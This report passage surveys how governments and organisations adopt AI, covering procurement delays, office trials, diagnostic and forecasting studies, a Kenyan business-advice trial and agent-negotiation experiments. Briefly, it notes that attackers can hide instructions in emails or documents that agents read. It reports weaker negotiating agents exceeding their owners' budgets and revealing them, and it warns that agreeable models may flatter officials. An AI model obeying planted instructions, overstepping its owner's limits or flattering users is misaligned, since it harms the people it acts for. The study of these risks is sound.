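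Both figures can be right, because use cases range from a chatbot for one office to a programme that analyses imagery for whole military commands. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Her figure for the contract share may be out of date, since none of the newer sources updates it, but her claim that the military spends far more on AI than civilian agencies still seems sound.

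The military has also given more than three million military and civilian users access to Google's Gemini through its GenAI.mil platform, according to Jamison (2026), in *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies*. Jamison's examples are drafting routine messages and summarising policy guidance, so despite the wide access, people may be using it mostly for simple tasks.

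The department is the government's heaviest AI buyer, but its capacity to supervise AI has grown more slowly than its use of the technology. In January 2026 it adopted a strategy to become an "AI first" fighting force. A month later, the office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

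### From a request to daily use

Suppose an official at a benefits agency wants an AI assistant that summarises claimants' files and points out missing evidence. A private insurer could start a trial next week, but the official has to get through several stages first. A delay at any of them can leave the agency with an older model than the one it asked for.

Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so agencies have to predict well in advance what AI will do and how much it will cost. The separate Technology Modernization Fund is more flexible, but it requires extensive paperwork, and agencies are generally expected to repay the money. Some officials Brookings interviewed had superiors who were interested in AI but couldn't divert funds from more urgent work.

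**Procurement.** The agency must then describe what it needs and compare suppliers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. Veterans Affairs officials buying a system to support benefits decisions struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few technical experts.

Pay is one reason for the shortage. Most federal salaries are capped at $195,200, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. The institute campaigns for faster adoption, but the salary cap is public record.

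An agency can save time by accepting what a supplier offers. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, got a customer-service chatbot as an extra with its building-maintenance software. The Government Accountability Office warns that such purchases may lack contract terms to deal with rising costs or a model that becomes less reliable. Buyers also fear choosing the wrong product. One senior official compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s, most of which lost to Google.

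Agencies have made little effort to learn from one another's AI purchases. Officials at all the agencies GAO selected said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI, as FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* reports. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined was systematically recording what it had learned.

The agency has to get the claimants' files into a form the assistant can read and settle in the contract who owns what the model produces. The Federal Emergency Management Agency couldn't share some of its model's geographic results with federal and state partners because it hadn't obtained the rights when it signed the contract, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

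**Security approval.** Cloud software normally needs a government-wide authorisation, and each agency must also approve a system before using it. Both reviews assess a product at one moment, and a major change can trigger another assessment, so they suit software that changes once a year better than a model that its supplier keeps improving. AI agents add a further risk because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. The America First Policy Institute reports that some agencies have delayed or abandoned agents for lack of a clear security standard.

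If an AI assistant's output becomes a principal basis for granting or refusing benefits, the agency must test the assistant, assess its effects, monitor it and provide a way to appeal. These duties protect claimants, and dropping them to speed up the process could do serious harm. Other rules are harder to defend here. For example, an agency may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to survey the public about a new tool, and approval takes six to nine months.

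Even after the assistant is approved, caseworkers may not use it. In the InnovateUS survey, 19 per cent of public workers who had never used generative AI were unsure whether their employer allowed it. Technologists told Brookings that successful pilots depended on a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment, and that White House directives helped them justify it. The current administration has pushed AI hard, but Brookings thinks employees may have become more reluctant to adopt it because DOGE linked it to job cuts.

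Some of these stages have become easier. Agencies can use centrally negotiated contracts and a shared testing platform, and the government is speeding up its cloud authorisations. None of these studies timed a set of tools through every stage, so it isn't clear which delay matters most. Brookings and GAO rely largely on what officials told them, and officials may find it easier to blame procurement rules than their own managers.

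Contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed systems whose origins agencies disclosed, but in only about half of those not yet deployed. Perhaps agencies have recently become better at building their own tools. Or perhaps they can build prototypes but need a supplier to deploy them, in which case the shortage of in-house experts limits deployment more than it limits experiments.

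### Fear of blame

Yu, Talwalkar and two colleagues (2025) examine the last stage in more detail in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* They interviewed 16 people from medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about why professionals do or don't consult AI when it is available. Four considerations recurred: the professional's experience, their view of the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others, such as patients or employers.

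Journalists, lawyers and public health workers used AI to search and organise large sets of documents, but doctors seldom used it to review patients' histories. The consequences of a mistake for the user help explain the difference. A journalist can check a bad search result and may at worst get a reprimand, whereas a doctor who misses something in a patient's history may face a malpractice claim. The interviewees didn't know whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company would be liable.

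One interviewee said that judges may avoid AI because a wrong decision could count against them in a later election. This supports the earlier argument that public officials take the blame for failures but share little of the gain. It also suggests that AI will spread first through administrative work where mistakes do little harm, and only later to the decisions that matter most to the public.

Some of the caution came from experience. When a public health worker asked a model to explain vaccines to Black Americans, it compared them to a bulletproof vest. When the worker tried again more recently, the model no longer did this. People who were right to reject an early model may keep avoiding its successors, although several interviewees had warmed to AI as they used it more.

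The study offers some evidence that these motives can stop an official from using AI, but it is too small to show how common any of them are. Only two interviewees came from law and four from the public sector, and some were researchers who worked with practitioners.

### Legislatures, courts, regulators and non-profits

Institutions outside the executive branch publish much less about their use of AI. GAO, Congress's auditor, listed ten AI use cases on its website in March 2026, according to New Space Economy, including a tool for exploring audit records and a generative AI assistant for staff. GAO has roughly 3,000 employees, and executive agencies of similar size listed 48 on average. GAO may be stricter about what it counts, but the comparison fits the worry that the executive will get more help from AI than the bodies that check it.

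Many regulators fall into the smaller groups in the inventory. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has about a thousand staff, while the companies it investigates can employ hundreds of thousands. Midsize agencies average 48 use cases and small ones average five, which suggests that regulators of this size have started to use AI but have few people to develop it. This is only an approximation, because the inventories don't separate regulators from other agencies.

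In courts, individuals seem to have started using AI before their institutions gave them guidance or training. When UNESCO surveyed judges, prosecutors and other legal officials in 96 countries for a report in 2024, 44 per cent had used AI tools for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had provided either. Some American courts have used software for years to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A lawyer told Yu and Talwalkar that these scores had begun to replace the testimony of probation officers, whom the defence could cross-examine. This can make a court's decisions harder to challenge.

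Non-profits may adopt cheap chatbots quickly and still be unable to build systems around their own records. Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees described welfare organisations with little capacity to maintain complex models, which should slow adoption. They also described public health and welfare bodies so short of money and staff that they found an assistant for writing and translation very attractive.

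### Trials in public offices

In the last three months of 2024, well before US agencies could get ChatGPT for a dollar, the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That is a large saving if it is accurate, but it depends on their estimates of how long the work would have taken without Copilot, and the trial had no control group.

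American workers give similar estimates. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of recent users said AI had saved them less than an hour that week, and 31 per cent said one to two hours.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran a separate Copilot trial with 1,000 licences and also observed staff doing set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the reported time savings had raised productivity. An average of minutes saved would not have shown the errors in spreadsheet analysis, which could matter a great deal if a minister relied on it.

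The most striking gains come from two offices in Brazil's Federal District. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 20-hour course that taught officials how language models work, how to write instructions for them, and how to protect confidential data. Staff used free versions of commercial chatbots, gave them the relevant laws, and removed names and case numbers from their questions. A person reviewed every document before the office issued it.

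The first office handles disciplinary cases in the health department. Its average processing time fell from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 in 2024. The second office checks spending and contracts in the economic development department. Its average processing time fell from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025, while its cases rose from 256 to 336 and its technical reports from 66 to 122.

Gomes concludes that lack of training was the main barrier, since the tools were free and the staff hadn't been using them. The results are consistent with that, but Gomes, who designed the method and taught the course, also became the manager of each office at about the same time as it got the AI. Both offices also reorganised how documents moved between staff, which could have shortened waiting times without any AI.

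The first office also had less work in 2024. It processed 1,581 cases, down from 1,752, and a shorter queue tends to move faster. In 2023 it had needed an emergency effort to clear a batch of old cases before their legal deadlines. Gomes calculates that the office could have processed 352 more cases in the time saved, but it didn't.

The second office's caseload grew, so a smaller caseload can't explain its results. But 2024 is a poor baseline because output had fallen that year. The office averaged 6.8 technical reports a month in 2023, 5.5 in 2024 and 10.2 in 2025, so output rose by about 85 per cent from 2024 but about 50 per cent from 2023. Even the smaller increase is large, and this office is the better of Gomes's two cases for thinking that the new way of working helped.

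In both cases, AI's effect can't be separated from that of other changes, because there was no similar, unchanged office for comparison. Faster reports also don't show that the decisions improved. The second office issued 286 recommendations to public managers, who were free to ignore them. Gomes estimates that the recommendations might prevent losses of $1.1 million to $5.2 million, but these figures come from a model, not audited savings.

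A stronger trial would randomly choose which of several similar offices got the training first. Reviewers who didn't know which offices had AI could then grade a sample of decisions, and researchers could later check how many were upheld on appeal.

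## Whether AI improves decisions, and whose: controlled experiments

Most randomised trials of access to AI have studied individuals rather than organisations. Many other experiments leave out the user and compare an AI system's answers with those of human experts. Neither kind directly shows how organisations make decisions with AI. Even if a model diagnoses a patient correctly, the doctor may not believe it, or the hospital may have no specialist free to treat the patient.

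### AI on its own: diagnosis

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system runs several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. It started each simulated case with only the patient's initial complaint, then chose which questions to ask and which tests to order before making a diagnosis. Generalist physicians worked through the same cases alone but with reference materials.

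According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1 per cent for the physicians. On 325 more typical cases from an emergency department, the system scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians 46.8 per cent. The tests it ordered would also have cost a third to a half as much as those the physicians ordered.

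Microsoft had reported an even larger gap in 2025, when an earlier version of the system scored 85.5 per cent on the journal cases and 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those physicians had restricted access to textbooks and colleagues. In the new study Microsoft allowed textbooks but not colleagues. It also left out specialists, who usually handle cases this hard. The system therefore beat generalists working alone, but the study didn't test it against a hospital's generalists and specialists working together. The emergency cases included only patients whom the hospital admitted, who were probably sicker than most emergency patients.

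Most of the accuracy of Microsoft's diagnostic system came from the model inside it. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, with only a short prompt, solved 78.9 per cent of the journal cases. Microsoft's panel of agents added about four points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000 from $8,400. On the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference. It helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, far more, raising its score on the journal cases from 46.4 per cent to nearly 69. This narrowed the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 from more than 32 points to about 14 when both used the panel. That is good news for late adopters, because better software made up over half of the weaker model's disadvantage.

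An older model may also be good enough. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in Science, in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, some based on real emergency cases. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so a hospital well over a year behind the frontier could have used a system that good.

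Neither study shows that patients do better when their doctors use AI. Microsoft plans to run its system alongside normal care at a Boston hospital, with consenting patients, and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This will replace simulated patients with real ones, but it won't compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't.

### AI on its own: forecasting

Many more government and company decisions require forecasts than diagnoses, and AI has recently caught up with the best human forecasters on at least one test. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this test, ForecastBench, in which participants estimate the probabilities of future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases on topics such as armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices, according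 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. The score therefore rewards confidence only when it is justified.

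In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reported that frontier models had better Brier scores than the human crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, but did significantly worse than a group of experts. The same year, researchers extrapolated the trend on ForecastBench and projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives their range as December 2025 to January 2028.

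In July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. For Cassi AI's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The institute thought the results were more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

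Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all come from one round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The institute adjusts for this difference statistically, but the adjustment becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

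AI systems look weaker in Metaculus's own comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that, as of May 2026, ordinary models were approaching the accuracy of the site's whole community but were still far below its professional forecasters. The comparison leaves out specialised forecasting systems built around the models, which Metaculus found to improve accuracy about as much as nine months of progress in the models. If so, a ministry with a good forecasting system and a nine-month-old model should forecast about as well as a company that puts its questions directly to the newest model.

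Parity is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams. But a model that only matches such teams can change who has good forecasts. A small regulator can't keep a team of superforecasters on staff, but it could probably afford a model that matches one. A hedge fund that already employs excellent forecasters gains much less from the same model, except in speed and volume.

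However, the regulator's questions may differ from those on the test. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the test's questions have been settled, and that most of these have short horizons and come from the databases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats it as an open question whether AI's accuracy will extend to vaguer questions about the distant future.

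### People with AI: the Kenyan trial

Owners of small businesses have to decide which problem to work on as well as how to solve it. The Kenyan trial that Alex Imas described is an unusually direct test of whether AI helps with this. Otis, Clarke and colleagues report the trial in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). In 2023, they used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of fast-food joints, poultry farms, cybercafés and other small firms. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most made between $15 and $340 a month in profit.

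The researchers randomly chose 322 owners to get an AI adviser, based on GPT-4, through WhatsApp. They instructed the adviser to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions and to allow for local conditions, so that an owner who needed money would hear about savings groups and not venture capital. The other 318 owners got a standard business guide as a kind of placebo, in case people reported better results merely because somebody had tried to help them. Only one owner mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

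Both groups received regular reminders to use what they had been given. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed them four times and combined their weekly and monthly revenues and profits into one index.

On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the businesses' results varied), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Earlier experiments with AI on narrower tasks had found gains of up to about 0.40. A gain that large would have shown up clearly in Kenya, so the trial is fairly strong evidence that the average owner gained little.

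But the average combines a loss for some businesses with a probable gain for others. The researchers had planned to compare businesses that performed above and below the median before the trial. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in Management Science, reports that AI made the weaker businesses do nearly 10 per cent worse, while the stronger ones may have done over 15 per cent better.

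The trial by Otis and colleagues provides stronger evidence that AI hurt the weaker businesses, and that the two groups fared differently, than that it helped the stronger ones. In the appendix, they adjust their results for the number of effects they tested. The adjusted p-value is 0.02 for the weaker businesses' loss, 0.02 for the difference between the two groups, and 0.09 for the stronger businesses' gain.

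Owners who already used ChatGPT at least once a week, over a third of the total, didn't seem to do better with the adviser than the rest. This is only mild evidence against the idea that early practice compounds into a lasting lead, because the estimate is imprecise and ChatGPT was less than a year old when the trial began, so nobody could have had much practice.

### Why the same advice helped some owners and hurt others

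In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They changed their minds after analysing the messages more fully and finding that both groups had asked about similar things and received similar answers. They also trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and did no better with the AI's replies.

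Stronger and weaker owners followed different suggestions. Owners with the AI adviser received nearly two dozen suggestions on average, some generic and some specific. Among weaker owners without AI, 39 per cent mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. Access to the AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners were more likely to find something that suited their business. For example, a cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories, and another owner found a way to get power during blackouts.

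Advice to offer a discount is easy to follow, but it can easily lose a business money. Suppose a stall sells 100 drinks a day for 50 shillings each, and each costs the owner 30, for a daily profit of 2,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price by 10 per cent, to 45 shillings, the profit on each drink falls from 20 shillings to 15, and the stall must sell 134 drinks a day to make as much as before. Attracting a third more customers is unlikely when every other stall on the street can cut its prices too.

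This explanation is less certain than the results. The researchers developed it afterwards from owners' written survey answers, after abandoning another plausible explanation. Owners also reported their own profits. GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer one might request the owner's costs before recommending a discount, which would help the weaker owners most, or it might produce a more convincing argument for the discount.

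The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the trial, *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, adds that the difficulty may be greater in emerging markets, because AI training data represent them less well and small firms have less money to absorb mistakes. That makes it risky to apply the percentages to a European ministry, which has lawyers and economists to catch a bad suggestion but also more people who might recommend one.

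### When AI helps weaker performers most

Many earlier experiments found the opposite pattern. Otis and colleagues review studies in which AI helped people write press releases, advertisements, consulting memos and replies to customers. Average performance rose, and the people worst at the work gained most, so AI narrowed the gap between workers.

In those experiments the researchers or employers had already chosen the task. If a customer's bill is wrong and the AI drafts a good reply, a weak employee can send it almost unchanged and do nearly as well as a strong one. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask, which of two dozen suggestions to believe, and how to carry them out. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the trial's researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, makes this point and predicts that most people will find AI useful for specific, narrow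 jobs such as summarising documents.

A public agency does both kinds of work. Its caseworkers write thousands of letters, and AI might bring the worst letters up to the standard of the best. Its director decides which complaints to investigate, and AI might help a good director with that decision but mislead a poor one. The agency could therefore see its letters improve, conclude that AI was working well, and not notice that its choices of what to investigate were getting worse.

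### Two kinds of judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model how AI can both narrow and widen gaps. They separate the skill of carrying out a task from two kinds of judgement. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be improved, and payoff judgement is the ability to know what to do once the situation is clear.

Imagine a worker who keeps improving a product until no further improvement comes to mind. In each round the worker spots an opportunity with probability γ, and each improvement is worth M after subtracting the effort it takes. The whole process is then worth

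V = γM / (1 − γ)

on average. A worker who spots an opportunity half the time makes one improvement on average, and a worker who spots one 60 per cent of the time makes one and a half. AI raises M, the value of each improvement, and it raises M most for people who were bad at carrying improvements out. But each person's M is still multiplied by the number of opportunities they find.

The table shows invented figures for two such workers. Without AI, the stronger worker's improvements are worth 20 each and the weaker worker's 10. An early AI tool raises these values to 22 and 18. A later tool carries out improvements so well that each is worth 60 for either worker.

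| Tool | Stronger worker | Weaker worker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Early AI | 33 | 18 | 15 |
| Later AI | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The early tool narrows the gap because it mostly replaces a skill that the weaker worker lacked. The later tool widens it because the two workers now differ only in judgement, and each good judgement is worth more than before. Agrawal and colleagues think experiments that found AI reducing inequality may reflect this early stage. But the stronger worker's lead in the example keeps shrinking when measured as a ratio, from 3 to 1.8 to 1.5, so whether AI widens the gap depends on the measure, as it did for adoption rates.

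Their example of payoff judgement is a doctor. Suppose the doctor makes the right diagnosis with probability p and knows a treatment for the disease with probability α. The right treatment is worth G, and treating the wrong disease does harm H. Before the cost of the doctor's effort, the average benefit to the patient is

α × [pG − (1 − p)H]

If G is 100 and H is 50, and AI raises p from 0.6 to 0.9, the part in brackets rises from 40 to 85. A doctor who always knows a treatment gains the full 45 from better diagnosis, while one who knows a treatment only a fifth of the time gains 9. In the model, people also put in less effort when a tool helps them. If effort falls too far, payoff judgement may no longer add to the value of the tool.

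Likewise, an excellent epidemic forecast could save many lives if the agency that gets it has vaccines in storage and the authority to distribute them, but it may achieve very little if the agency can only issue a press release.

The model only partly fits the Kenyan trial. It explains why the stronger owners might gain more, but in its basic form a tool leaves every user better off, and the weaker owners lost money. In the doctor example, someone without payoff judgement does nothing and gets zero, whereas the weaker owners acted, often wrongly. To explain their losses, the model would have to include users who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones and act anyway.

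Agrawal and colleagues also built the model to explain existing results, so its agreement with them isn't a test. A better test would be whether gaps widen as AI does more of the work of carrying out decisions. They may not, because generative AI itself supplies some of both kinds of judgement, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. An AI adviser that reliably recommended the gaming accessories and left out the discount would have helped the weaker owners too.

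### Trusting AI too much or too little

People in large organisations can also make mistakes like the weaker owners'. In the British trade department's trial, staff with Copilot analysed spreadsheets less accurately than colleagues without it. Otis and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 experiment on consulting work as evidence that AI advice can be mostly useful for one task and largely harmful for another.

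People can also make worse decisions by ignoring a system that is more accurate than they are. In the hardest cases in Microsoft's study, the AI was right 83 times in 100 and physicians 36. If a physician with the AI relied on their own answer in ten of 100 such cases, picked at random, the number of correct diagnoses would fall to about 78. Overruling the AI helps only if the physician can tell when they are more likely than the AI to be right. Suppose they overruled it only in ten cases where the patient had mentioned something the AI didn't know. If the AI was right in three of those ten and the physician in seven, the total would rise to 87.

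The philosopher Benjamin Lange argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that users should not always adopt the answers of a system that is reliably more accurate than they are. The argument for always doing so is that mixing in their own reasoning will make them less accurate on average. Lange objects that users tend to assume a successful system has already accounted for whatever they know, and the system gives few signs of uncertainty when it hasn't.

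He would have users withhold or revisit their trust in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably didn't take into account.

Otherwise they should defer to it. These rules are sensible but hard for users to apply. A stallholder who couldn't tell that a discount was bad advice might also not realise that the AI knew nothing about the competing stalls. The first rule would also exclude most large policy questions, since nobody has validated an AI system on them. For those questions, an official would have to treat the AI's answer as one argument among several, however well it had done on diagnoses.

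If an official asks an agreeable model whether a favoured policy will work, its support may look like a second opinion when it mostly repeats the official's own view. The Kenyan trial doesn't show how much damage such flattery does, because every owner with AI had the same adviser. A trial could measure this by giving half the users an adviser that agrees readily and the other half one that looks for objections, then comparing both how their decisions turned out and how much they liked the advice.

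### What adoption alone predicts

These experiments suggest that if two organisations adopt the same model at the same time, their routine work will become more alike. They give much less reason to expect this of the choices that matter most, such as which problem to tackle or which advice to follow. In Kenya, giving everyone the same AI would probably have widened the gap between strong and weak businesses. For example, if a strong business earning 300 gained 15 per cent and a weak one earning 100 lost 10 per cent, they would earn 345 and 90, and the ratio between their earnings would rise from 3 to 3.8.

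So adopting AI late doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. The weaker Kenyan owners were better off without an AI adviser. A regulator with poor judgement might also do better to wait for a more reliable system, unless it is in a contest with a company that already has one.

The Kenyan owners could also act on their decisions themselves. In an agency, one person may consult the AI, another approve its recommendation and a third carry it out. Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI can change which of these people should decide, because skill at producing an analysis loses value compared with the judgement to use it. An agency that gives everyone AI but keeps the same chain of approval might produce far more analysis without making better decisions. The trials in public offices mainly measured time and output, so they can't show whether this happens.

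Two months may also be too short to judge a decision. A discount that loses money at first could win customers who still come back a year later, so some of the weaker owners' losses may have been investments. Judging a pension reform or a treaty would take decades, and the AI that gave the advice would be obsolete by then.

Most importantly, the experimenters could always say what counted as success. A diagnosis is right or wrong, an event happens or doesn't, and nearly every shopkeeper wants a higher profit. But in a drought, a water agency with an excellent forecast of August reservoir levels may still have to choose between farmers who will lose their crops and a city that will run short. The forecast can settle disagreement about how bad the drought will be, but an experimenter would have to choose between the farmers and the city before testing whether AI improved the agency's decision.

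## What happens when one side has the better AI: negotiation experiments

A regulator reviewing a merger has an opponent, unlike the Kenyan shopkeepers and the doctors in Microsoft's study, and that opponent may have better AI. The nearest controlled evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents of unequal strength bargain for their owners, which let researchers measure in dollars who got the better deal.

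### Project Deal

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second-hand market that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up in December 2025 for 69 volunteers among its San Francisco staff. Each person got a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The agents' owners then met to hand over the goods.

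Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't learn how the markets differed, or which one was real, until they had answered a survey. Because people offered the same belongings in every market, Anthropic could compare how the same person or item did with each model.

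| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

People in the real market averaged about five deals each, counting both purchases and sales, out of 186 in total, so a difference of two deals is large. The price effects are less certain, with p-values that imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 30 cents to $5 for sellers and 50 cents to $4.40 for buyers.

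The median item sold for $12, so the stronger model was worth about 22 per cent of the median price to a seller and 20 per cent to a buyer. These percentages somewhat overstate the advantage, because a few expensive items can raise the average gain without moving the median price. As shares of the mean price, $20.05, the gains are 13 and 12 per cent. If the two effects add up, an item sold for about $5 more when the seller had Opus and the buyer had Haiku than when the seller had Haiku and the buyer had Opus. In the most striking case, a seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

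Because the agents chose whom to deal with, some of the price advantage may have come from finding keener buyers or cheaper sellers. That would still benefit the agents' owners, but it wouldn't be evidence of better bargaining.

The owners' instructions about how to bargain seemed to matter much less. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set much higher asking prices. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than other buyers. The agents did follow their instructions; one, for example, haggled as a weepy, down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request.

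Other experiments have found that instructions matter more. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a 2025 paper, summarises one by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for their negotiating agents. The results varied more than when people bargained directly, so differences between the people had carried over into their agents' deals. Perhaps a carefully written strategy helps an agent more than telling it to be tough.

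Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) returned to the question in a more controlled experiment, in which employees in six offices had agents trade books for them. It re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A public body that can't give its agent the relevant files might have the same problem even with the best model.

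### Losing without noticing

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku, both very close to the midpoint of 4. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred their Opus market and 11 their Haiku market, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345).

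A survey of 28 people is too small to show that nobody can tell the difference. The true share who would prefer the stronger model's results could be from about 42 to 76 per cent. People also ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone might sensibly prefer an overpriced book they wanted to a bargain on something they didn't want. Still, participants saw the results of all four markets, which made comparison unusually easy, whereas outside an experiment the bike's owner would know only that it had sold for $38.

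This matters for diffusion because a group that can't see its disadvantage has no reason to upgrade. A shop that loses customers to a faster rival can tell that something is wrong and may buy the rival's software. But a town council whose agent agrees to a slightly worse contract each time may be satisfied with the agent, so competition would do little to make the council upgrade sooner.

Organisations that make many deals could test whether a weaker model puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose the prices of comparable purchases have a standard deviation of $20 and a better model saves $2.45 on each. A buyer would need about a thousand purchases with each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the saving. A supermarket chain could run this test, but a council that signs a dozen contracts a year could not. Companies that sell the stronger models have a reason to tell customers about the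 disadvantage, although customers may find the claim hard to check.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two remedies that don't require the losing side to notice its disadvantage: guaranteeing everybody a basic agent service, and giving agents credentials so that people can choose to deal only with agents similar in ability to their own. Credentials might work for selling bicycles, but a regulator can't refuse to deal with a company because it has better agents.

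### Do other experiments agree?

An earlier simulation found the same pattern with much larger purchases. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. Compared with two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with each other, using a weaker model as the seller lowered the price by 9.5 per cent on average and 14 per cent in the worst case, while using a weaker model as the buyer raised it by about 2 per cent. The seller's profit would fall by more than 9.5 per cent, because its costs stay the same.

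Weaker agents also broke their owners' rules. The smallest model in the main comparison exceeded its budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked for it, then paid more than the listed retail price.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the best test of whether these results generalise. It reports 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A manufacturer that makes a product for $30 a unit bargains with a retailer that can sell it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high or low. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree within ten rounds.

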